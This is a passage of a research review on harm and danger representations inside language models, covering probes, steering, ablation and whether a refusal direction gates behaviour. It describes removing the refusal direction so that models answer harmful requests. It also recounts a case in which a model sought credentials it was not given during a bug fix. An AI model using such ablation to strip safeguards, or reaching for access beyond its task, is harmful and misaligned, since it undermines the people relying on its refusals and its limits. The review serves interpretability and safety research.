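# Internal danger representations in language models and whether they gate behaviour

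## What a danger representation is and how it is tested

A danger representation is a pattern in a language model's internal activity that tracks harm, risk or threat, whether in a request, in a situation, or in something the model is about to do. Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but nobody writes out a rule for telling them from harmless ones. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and the distinction must be somewhere in what the model computes with them. If researchers can find it, they may be able to use it as a warning, strengthen it, or work out why it sometimes fails.

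This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed that field and asked whether knowing how models work makes them safer. They caution that locating a mechanism, and even confirming that it has an effect, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour, which applies to every experiment on danger signals.

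### Inside a chat model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. Both add their output to the list, so that, writing $h_\ell$ for the list after layer $\ell$,

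$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation. Because each layer adds to the total, later layers can use information that an early layer added. Researchers can also change an activation partway through the computation by adding to it or subtracting from it.

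An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Much of the research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation in some settings and list concepts for which it fails.

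Software wraps each request to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed frame of control tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The control tokens after the request are a convenient place to measure because attention can already have carried forward information from the whole request, and the model has not yet begun its answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their measurements there in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. *HARC* (2026) notes that earlier work read refusal at these template tokens but read harmfulness at the instruction itself, so two papers on "the danger signal" may be describing signals from different places in the prompt.

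Refusal is a trained behaviour. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers fine-tune it, or train it further, to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. To count refusals, many experiments search the model's answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute but counts gibberish as compliance. Other experiments use a second language model as a judge. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) compared such a judge with human labels on 600 examples and found 92.5% agreement. The judge mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse.

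### Four things called danger

The literature uses "danger" and its neighbours for at least four things.

The most studied kind of danger is the harmful request. Arditi and colleagues compared instructions from collections of harmful prompts with everyday tasks from the Alpaca dataset. Here a prompt counts as dangerous because of what the user wants done.

A high-stakes situation is different because the user may have no harmful intent. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a context in which a model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, such as medical or investment advice. Its examples include an angry complaint about negligence on a building site, which is high-stakes, and an equally heated message about where to have dinner, which is low-stakes.

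Danger can also come from the model's own actions. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on its tests of the model), Anthropic described internal features that were active when early versions of the model took actions that were unsafe or broke a rule. In one case, a user had asked only for a bug fix and a signed commit, and the model searched for credentials it did not have. A feature for unsafe or risky code was most active when the model proposed reading the credentials from another program's memory.

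The last kind of danger representation is the concept of threat or fear. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average across emotions. One of the resulting vectors represents "afraid". To check that such vectors respond to meaning, they took a sentence about swallowing Tylenol for back pain and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous, and the emotion readings changed with the dose. The researchers stress that these results do not imply that the model feels anything.

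These four can easily occur separately. Someone who writes that an intruder is at the door and their phone is nearly dead describes a threat, and the stakes are high, but the request is innocent. A polite request for a phishing email is harmful but expresses no fear. An agent that deletes a colleague's files during a routine task does something wrong even though nobody asked for harm. A detector built on one kind of example may well miss the others, so the first thing to check in any study is which examples it contrasts.

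### Finding and reading a direction

The simplest way to find a candidate signal is to take the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones (Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each), records the activations at one layer and one token position, and averages each set. If $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the two averages, the direction is

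$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

where $\hat r$ is the same arrow shrunk to length one. To read the signal in a new activation $h$, one projects onto the direction:

$$s = \hat r \cdot h.$$

The score $s$ measures how far $h$ lies along the arrow. Two further formulas change the signal. Removal, or directional ablation, takes out whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. Addition, the usual form of steering, pushes the activation along it with a strength $\alpha$:

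$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha r.$$

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that activations average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$ = (2, 0) and $\hat r$ = (1, 0), so the signal is the first coordinate of an activation. The signal is 3 for the harmful mean and 1 for the harmless mean, and a threshold halfway between them is 2. Let a new activation be (2.5, 3), and let $\alpha$ be 1.

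| Operation | Result | Reading | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | (2.5, 3) | 2.5 | harmful |
| Remove the direction | (0, 3) | 0 | harmless |
| Add the direction | (4.5, 3) | 4.5 | harmful |
| Add (0, 2), an equally long vector at right angles | (2.5, 5) | 2.5 | harmful |

Removal sets the first coordinate to 0. Typical harmless prompts have a value of 1, so removal puts a harmful activation where neither group normally lies instead of making it a typical harmless one. Addition has its clearest effect on activations that start on the harmless side of the line. For example, it would move an activation from (1.5, 3), which is classified as harmless, to (3.5, 3), which is classified as harmful. The table does not show what the model would write after either change. That depends on whether later layers use the first coordinate, which only an experiment on the model's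 output can settle.

A probe does the same reading with a small trained classifier, usually of the form $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to match the labels, and $\sigma$ keeps $p$ between 0 and 1. McKenzie and colleagues built their probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. A conversation has many tokens but needs a single score, so they compared several ways of combining the evidence across tokens. Probes that used the whole conversation did best, and one that used only the last token did consistently poorly.

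A probe will use any feature that separates the two sets of labels, including a tell-tale word, and with enough capacity it can also fit noise. A standard check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. This detects a probe flexible enough to fit any labels, but not one that consistently relies on the wrong feature.

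Papers report the quality of a reading in two ways, which can give widely different results. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of prompts that fall on the correct side of it. AUC, also written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and 0.5 is chance while 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two harmful prompts score 2.5 and 3.5 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 1.5. The AUC is 1, and a threshold of 2 classifies all four correctly. If a change of language or subject then raises every score by 2, the AUC is still 1 because the ranking hasn't changed, but the old threshold flags all four prompts as harmful and accuracy drops to a half.

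Even without such a shift, a probe with a high AUC can miss many high-stakes conversations when few false alarms are allowed. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues favoured had an average AUC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, at a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%.

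### Intervening on the signal

Reading a signal leaves open whether the model does anything with it, so researchers also change the signal and watch the output.

The two usual interventions, ablation and addition, differ in where they are applied. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which follows the common recipe on Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, removes the direction after every layer and at every token, but adds it at a single layer. Removal has to cover every layer because a later one might write the signal back in. If refusals stop after removal, something along that direction was contributing to them. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the same answer by another route. Successful steering is also ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it can affect several features at once or produce the expected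 behaviour through a pathway the model would not normally use.

Interchange avoids some of this by using only activations that the model produced itself. The researcher runs two matched prompts, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and looks for a change in the answer. In one example, *SafeDepth* (2026) pairs a prompt for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair login flaws with a prompt for one that teaches attackers to exploit them. Copying the state from the harmful run into the harmless one made the model open with something close to a refusal, although it was still answering the original task. Copying the harmless run's own state back into it reproduced the normal answer exactly, and a random replacement of the same size caused no refusal. Interchange cannot isolate a concept if the prompts also differ in other ways. For example, if they differ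 in tone as well as intent, the swap transfers both.

All of these methods begin with a concept that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary,

$$h \approx z_1 f_1 + z_2 f_2 + \dots,$$

with nearly all the strengths $z_i$ equal to zero. Each $f_i$ is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and they can read it or steer along it like any other. The training does not name the features. People, or other models, look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a label, and the label can mislead. When Anthropic searched training transcripts for worrying features, it had to discard groups in which the model was merely reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. SAEs also vary from one training run to the next,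 and a broad feature may fail to activate because a narrower one has taken its place.

Any of these interventions disturbs the model, which may make it stop refusing for reasons unrelated to the representation being tested. A matched random control checks for this by applying the same operation, at the same place and of the same size, with a random vector. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the model Qwen3-4B refused 68.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a standard set of safe and unsafe prompts. Steering along a feature chosen for its link to refusal raised that to 95%, while steering along a random feature cut it to 2.3%. Someone who tested only the random feature could have wrongly concluded that it specifically controls refusal. The study counted refusals by stock phrases, so some of the lost refusals may be broken text.

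Random vectors are not always so destructive, and the difference seems to depend largely on dose. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one under study. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the cosine between the two in Qwen3-4B was within about 0.02 of zero. Random pushes had no systematic effect on how often the model declined to answer, though the control was run only once. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested three random directions and found no effect when the push was shorter than the activation. When the push was longer, one of the three turned 16 of 30 refusals into wrong answers. A fair comparison therefore needs vectors of equal length, a moderate dose, and more than one random draw.

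A test also needs the right outcome measure. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared removing a concept's direction with removing random directions, using ten random directions for each of 472 pairings of a concept with a model. Removing the concept's direction cut the separation between the two groups of activations by 66.3% on average, while removing random directions had no more effect than chance would predict. This is strong evidence that the direction carries the concept, but because separation is a property of the activations, it does not show whether any model behaved differently.

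### Decodable, used, gate

Claims about danger signals come in three strengths, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim about a danger representation is that it is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations on prompts the probe has not seen. A decodable signal may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called the disconnect between the probe and the model it reads a main limitation of the method. The same harm direction can be used to test both decodability and effect on behaviour. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* uses the score along the direction to measure decodability, and adds or removes the direction to test for an effect on refusal.

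A stronger claim is that the model causally uses the signal, so that changing it changes the output more than a matched random change would. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the difference between the two claims in a task about true and deceptive statements. It used an SAE to split the activations into features, then ranked them separately by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer substantially more often than removing the same number of random features or of features that only the probe relied on. Much of what the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answer.

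A weak probe result is also poor evidence that a signal has no effect on a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the tokens covering the objects flipped the prediction, although a probe recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens, but swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

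The strongest claim is that the signal is a gate, meaning that it at least partly determines whether the model refuses or complies. A model can use a harm signal without gating on it. For example, the signal might only make the tone more serious or add a warning to a full answer.

Evidence for a gate usually takes the form of necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when one removes the component. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score,

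$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{behaviour after removal}}{\text{behaviour before}},$$

so if a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and 9 once a direction is gone, the score is 0.9. A component is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. In the strict test, the researcher holds everything outside the component at values from a run that lacks the behaviour. Experiments on refusal mostly use a looser test: they add the signal to a harmless prompt and let the rest of the model respond. Success then means that the signal is enough to set off refusal in a working model, which still supplies the machinery that carries the refusal out. Arditi and colleagues reported both necessity and sufficiency, in this looser sense, for a single refusal direction. Clean results of the kind are unusual. According to Barez and colleagues, the set of components that researchers identify for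 a behaviour is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in it.

Both tests also rely on forcing the signal to values chosen by a researcher. A gate should also explain what the model does without intervention, including its mistakes. *SafeDepth* provides such a check. Its probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946 at layer 16. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts were classified as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Either the signal the probes detect does not determine refusal by itself, or refusal requires a stronger signal than the probe's cut-off. The count alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right, but in either case a monitor using the probe would have flagged those 62 prompts.

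## Whether the readable signal is harm or only wording

A monitor that reads a danger signal can fail if the signal tracks wording instead of harm. Researchers usually train a harm probe on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, but these sets differ in more than harm. For example, the harmful prompts may share a writing style or mention weapons and drugs more often. A probe that relies on such differences would miss a harmful request in unfamiliar phrasing and would flag a programmer's harmless question about how to kill (stop) a Python process.

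### Harm is decodable before safety training

If safety training created the signal, a model without that training would lack it. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the chat model its developer made from it by further training (post-training). The prompts came from JailbreakBench, which matches each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one of similar sentence structure. Weng and colleagues trained separate probes for each layer on 70 of these prompt pairs and tested them on the other 30.

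Averaged over layers, the AUC did not systematically rise after post-training. In all 36 models, probes detected harm better from what attention adds to the residual stream than from what the MLPs add, most clearly in the early layers. This gap was larger in the chat models, mainly because the MLP output had become less readable. The base models could therefore already separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and post-training seems to matter more for the decision to refuse. This is not very surprising, since the large share of human writing used to train base models includes a great deal of text about fraud, poison and violence, and about how people react to them.

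Weng and colleagues measured base models at the last token of the plain prompt but chat models inside the chat template, just before the answer, which weakens this comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gave the base model and its successors the same tokens, with no template. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same words with harmful intent. Probes on the base models reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on types of prompt absent from the probes' training data.

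Tsatsos then applied each base-model probe, unchanged, to the chat model made from the same base, and the AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.027. It changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training the same bases on text from its R1 model. New probes trained on the chat models had AUCs 0.016 to 0.052 higher than those of the base-model probes on the base models. Post-training may therefore make harm a little easier to read, but most of the signal was already in the base models.

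The successors do not represent harm in quite the same direction as the base models, however. Tsatsos measured the angle between the old and new harm directions and found 17° to 35°. To see how much a rotation should matter, let $d'$ be the distance between the average scores of the two classes, in units of the spread within each class. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of equal width, then

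$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If a rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only change, the old probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation that a new probe could find, or 87% at 30°. For the four DeepSeek models this predicts 82% to 86%, and the old probes in fact kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation probably lies in directions that the probes ignore. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

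The signal grows with depth within a model. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) fitted a harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its cosine with the activation at the last token. The cosine for harmful prompts was near zero up to about layer 8 of 32, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or more. It stayed near zero on average for harmless prompts. Three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and it held when the prompts were paraphrased.

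These results establish that harmful and harmless prompts are separable, but a signal for style or vocabulary could also be present in base models and survive post-training. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives a first hint that the choice of prompts matters. It trained probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reports F1, a score that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. F1 was 99% on the WildJailbreak dataset but only 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0. The paper concludes that safety information in the model is linearly separable, but these scores are weak evidence for that because the probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a single linear boundary in the model's 4,096-dimensional activations needs about 4,100.

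### The case that probes learn wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough critique of harm probes in *False Sense of Security*. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the last-layer activation at the last token in chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98% in every combination.

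They then trained the probes on some datasets and tested them on others. For training, they used Alpaca as the harmless prompts and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful ones. For testing, they used Dolly as the harmless prompts and HarmBench and AdvBench as the harmful ones. Across seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts. Larger models did not help; the probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.4% of the AdvBench prompts after training on ForbiddenQuestions. The choice of training set mattered a great deal. In all seven models, probes trained on BeaverTailsEval caught more prompts from both harmful test sets than probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

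Wang and colleagues next tested whether reaching the original 98% required a language model. They trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, on the same data. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Probes on the language model's first layer, where it has done very little processing, still reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar data. These results show that a classifier can score high on these datasets using little more than the words, so a high score is not evidence that a probe detects harm. They do not prove that the later-layer probes use word counts.

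The most direct test removed the harm from prompts but kept their form. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. A probe that responded mainly to harm would have classified most of them as harmless.

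Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned, harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts. The share that the probes correctly classified as harmless rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. They conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, the typical ways these datasets phrase requests. They also tested the probes on the safe prompts in XSTest. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of them as harmful, which Wang and colleagues attribute to trigger words.

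The results on the cleaned prompts are strong evidence about these probes, but it is less clear what they show about the models. The training data contained no harmless prompts in the style of AdvBench, so style and harm predicted the label equally well. A probe trained on this data might pick up style even if the model represented harm well. Wang and colleagues also attribute the failure to the probes. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every collection. However, that test did not include the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so a model that answered from keywords might also have passed.

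The recovery after paraphrase may also have another explanation. In the test on new datasets, these probes classified most prompts unlike their training data as harmless, including most of the harmful ones. GPT-4o's paraphrases were unlike the training data too. A probe that labels such prompts harmless will score well on paraphrased harmless prompts regardless of what the prompts mean. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would show whether the probes still detect them, but Wang and colleagues paraphrased only the cleaned ones.

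### Varying harm and alarming words separately

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether the signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B follows harm or alarming wording by varying the two independently. The study used a pre-registered two-by-two design with 120 prompts in each group, and the list of alarming words and the labels were fixed before any results were in. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, and Kwon split them by whether they contained a word from the list, which covered violence, weapons, drugs, hacking and similar topics. A request for help with insider trading, for example, is harmful but contains no such word. The alarming-sounding harmless prompts came from the safe half of XSTest, and the plain harmless ones came from Alpaca.

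| Prompts | Refused | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, sounds alarming | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | 8% | 0.035 |

The absence of alarming words made no difference to refusals of harmful prompts and practically none to the probe's score. Kwon also fitted a logistic regression to the refusals,

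$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + 5.12 \times \text{harmful} + 2.20 \times \text{alarming},$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusal and the two variables are 1 or 0. The weight on harm is more than twice the weight on alarming wording. The exact value of 5.12 means little, however. Because the model refused every harmful prompt, a regression without some penalty on large weights would push this weight towards infinity.

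Alarming words also cannot raise a refusal rate that is already 100%. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of those without them and 12% of the harmless prompts that sounded alarming. Harm had a weight of 2.83, which multiplies the odds of refusal by about 17, and alarming wording had a weight of 0.55, which multiplies them by about 1.7. In both small models, refusal depends mostly on harm and less on wording.

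The difference between 59% and 8% for harmless prompts is harder to interpret. All the alarmingly worded prompts come from XSTest and all the plain ones from Alpaca, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the datasets. Kwon treats the difference as an upper limit on the effect of the wording.

This experiment answers only part of Wang and colleagues' objection. Both harmful groups come from AdvBench and share its phrasing. Kwon trained the probe to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, and a probe that recognised only AdvBench's style would also give both groups a score of about 0.98. The result rules out heavy dependence on the listed words but not on instructional patterns.

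XSTest is a better test of the probe because its safe and unsafe prompts share a source and many alarming words. Kwon's probe gave the unsafe prompts an average score of 0.49 and the safe ones 0.21, with an AUC of 0.79. Only 12% of the safe prompts scored above 0.5. The probe therefore detects something about harm that neither AdvBench's style nor alarming vocabulary easily explains. But an AUC of 0.79 means that when an unsafe prompt is paired at random with a safe one, the safe one scores higher about one time in five. Harmful AdvBench prompts averaged 0.97, so familiar phrasing raises the score greatly.

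Kwon tried to fix this by adding harmful prompts from another collection, MaliciousInstruct, to the training data. The average score rose by 0.40 for both unsafe XSTest prompts (from 0.49 to 0.89) and safe ones (from 0.21 to 0.61), and false alarms rose from 12% to 64%. The probe still ranked the prompts about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.79. A higher threshold would bring the false alarms back down, and the probe would then miss about as many harmful prompts as the first one did.

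### How far the findings conflict

The two studies disagree most directly on the safe half of XSTest, where Wang and colleagues found false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts and Kwon found 12%. Kwon used a much smaller model, a different classifier and different training data, and probed layer 12 of 28, whereas Wang and colleagues probed the last layer. Any of these differences could matter, but Wang and colleagues' checks make the layer and the classifier unlikely to be the main cause. Their probes on the middle layers caught 31.7% to 46.0% of AdvBench prompts, compared with 34.2% to 43.4% for the last layer. On Gemma-3-4B, a logistic regression and a small neural network misjudged the cleaned prompts about as badly as the support vector machine did.

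A difference in training data alone can explain a gap of this size. When Kwon kept the model and test prompts the same but changed the training data, false alarms rose from 12% to 64%, well within Wang and colleagues' range. The AUC did not change, so a false-alarm rate at one threshold is very little evidence of what a probe reads.

Misplaced thresholds cannot explain all of the failures Wang and colleagues report. They give no AUC for the new datasets, each of which contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, but their accuracy figures allow a partial check. If a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, any threshold will flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts as of the harmless ones. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, however, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of harmful HarmBench prompts. The ranking itself is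 wrong in those cases, so changing the threshold would not fix it. With Qwen2.5-14B and ForbiddenQuestions, for example, the probe flagged 11% of Dolly and 2% of HarmBench.

| Harmful training prompts | Test prompts | Flagged at a fixed threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | HarmBench and Dolly | 0–31% of harmful, 5–21% of harmless | not reported |
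| AdvBench (Kwon) | XSTest | 12% of harmless | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct (Kwon) | XSTest | 64% of harmless | 0.78 |
| XSTest (Tsatsos) | OR-Bench | 59–81% of harmful, 29–42% of harmless but alarming | 0.67–0.84 |

Tsatsos measured both kinds of failure and compared each probe with classifiers that see only the text. On XSTest, the best text classifier, which used short sequences of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728. Prompt length alone gave 0.508, close to chance. The probes on the four base models beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and beat it on every group of prompts held out from training. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about harm beyond the surface of the text, even before safety training.

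The probes' advantage over text classifiers shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts are meant to sound harmful. Text classifiers trained on XSTest scored 0.640 there, and the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes' lead was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B but still 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. Their ranking got worse but stayed above chance in all four models.

The thresholds also did not transfer well between datasets. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but at that threshold the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. At the default threshold they caught 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. A filter using the default threshold would therefore block about a third of such requests,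 though some of these errors may be disagreements about labels, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process.

Larger comparisons across datasets also find that ranking gets worse, though by less than the near-zero accuracies suggest. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) assembled 18 datasets with 105,000 samples and tested classifiers on datasets left out of training. Its prompts include jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), so its label "malicious" is broader than "harmful". *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that the pooled AUC in that study was 8 to 16 points lower than in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* also looked for SAE features that identify a dataset and found that they did not causally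 account for the gap. Shortcuts are therefore a plausible explanation of poor transfer, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

David and Fomin's own experiments suggest that the answer also depends on the model. Using 13 benchmarks, they tested whether a malicious direction derived from some sources could rank the prompts from a source left out. The AUC was 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Gemma-4-12B. Gemma's AUC rose to 0.93 when they added a short instruction to classify the message. Gemma evidently had information that separates malicious prompts across sources, but without the instruction that information did not lie along one shared direction at the point where the probe was applied. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect true harmfulness.

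These studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang and colleagues are right that a harm probe built the usual way, with harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, may learn mostly the difference between the collections. They also take the results as a sign that the models' internal representations follow structure more than meaning, which is harder to accept. On XSTest, where both classes contain the alarming words, Tsatsos's probes far outperform a text-only baseline, and Kwon's probe ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones about four times in five. The activations seem to carry both harm and wording, and the training data largely determines how much of each the probe learns.

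### What a probe must pass

A high AUC on held-out prompts from the training datasets is weak evidence that a probe detects harm, because a classifier that uses only word counts can score nearly as high. The random-label check does not solve this problem, because a probe that relies on phrasing can still pass it.

Before claiming that a probe reads harm, researchers should show that it beats a text-only classifier trained and tested on the same data. As Tsatsos recommends, this should hold on at least one dataset that neither has seen. A lead of 0.03 on a new dataset supports a much weaker claim than a lead of 0.20.

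The test prompts should also separate harm from wording. Harmless prompts with alarming words test for false alarms, and harmful prompts in plain or unfamiliar language test for misses. The best examples change as little as possible between prompts. In Sofroniew and colleagues' Tylenol test of emotion vectors, only the dose changed, so a difference in the reading could hardly come from style. JailbreakBench's pairs have similar sentence structure but different key words, so the AUC in Weng and colleagues' study could partly reflect vocabulary.

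Researchers should exclude whole sources from training and test the probe on both harmful and harmless prompts. They should report the AUC and the results at a threshold chosen in advance. If only the threshold has shifted, some labelled examples from the new setting can correct it. If the ranking has failed, the probe needs different training data, a different layer or a different design. Paraphrasing also helps if researchers reword both the harmful and the harmless prompts. A probe that detects harm should still flag a dangerous request after it is reworded, and should not flag a reworded innocent one.

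None of these probes has passed the full set of tests. Tsatsos's probes come closest. They were compared with a text baseline, tested on safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words, and tested on data from a separate source, where much of their advantage disappeared. Even a probe that passed every test would have learned harm as the labels define it. XSTest labels a prompt unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it in most applications, and people disagree about which prompts those are.

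## The refusal direction

The best-known evidence that a decodable harm signal also affects behaviour comes from Arditi and colleagues, who searched 13 open chat models for a direction that controls refusal and found one in each. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Choosing a direction by its effect

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts for each control token after the request, at every layer. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens therefore has 160 candidate directions.

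They chose among the candidates by intervening on the model, using a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. To avoid generating full answers for every candidate, they looked only at the probabilities for the first token of the answer. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot", the refusal score is

$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

A score of 0 means a refusal is as likely as not. Among the candidates that met three conditions, the best was the one whose removal gave the lowest average score on harmful prompts. Adding the direction had to raise the average score on harmless prompts above 0, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because removing a direction close to the output might only stop the model from writing "I". *Refusing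 Everything Looks Safe* (2026) treats selecting a direction by intervention as a stricter standard than correlation, which is the standard its own probe met.

With the chosen direction removed, the average score on the harmful validation prompts ranged from −14.4 in Gemma 2B to −4.2 in Qwen 72B, which corresponds to a refusal probability of only about 1.4%. The effect of adding the direction to harmless prompts varied much more. The average score was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B, which corresponds to near-certain refusal, but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B, a refusal probability of about 53%. These figures somewhat overstate the effects because they come from the prompts used to pick the direction.

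### What removal and addition did

The main test used 100 new harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 new harmless ones from Alpaca. The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, refusals fell sharply, and a separate safety classifier judged many of the answers unsafe.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B would normally answer a request for three physical health benefits of yoga with things like flexibility and less back pain. With the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

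Arditi and colleagues also permanently removed the direction from six of the models and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer. By default, each model receives a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Unmodified | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
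| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
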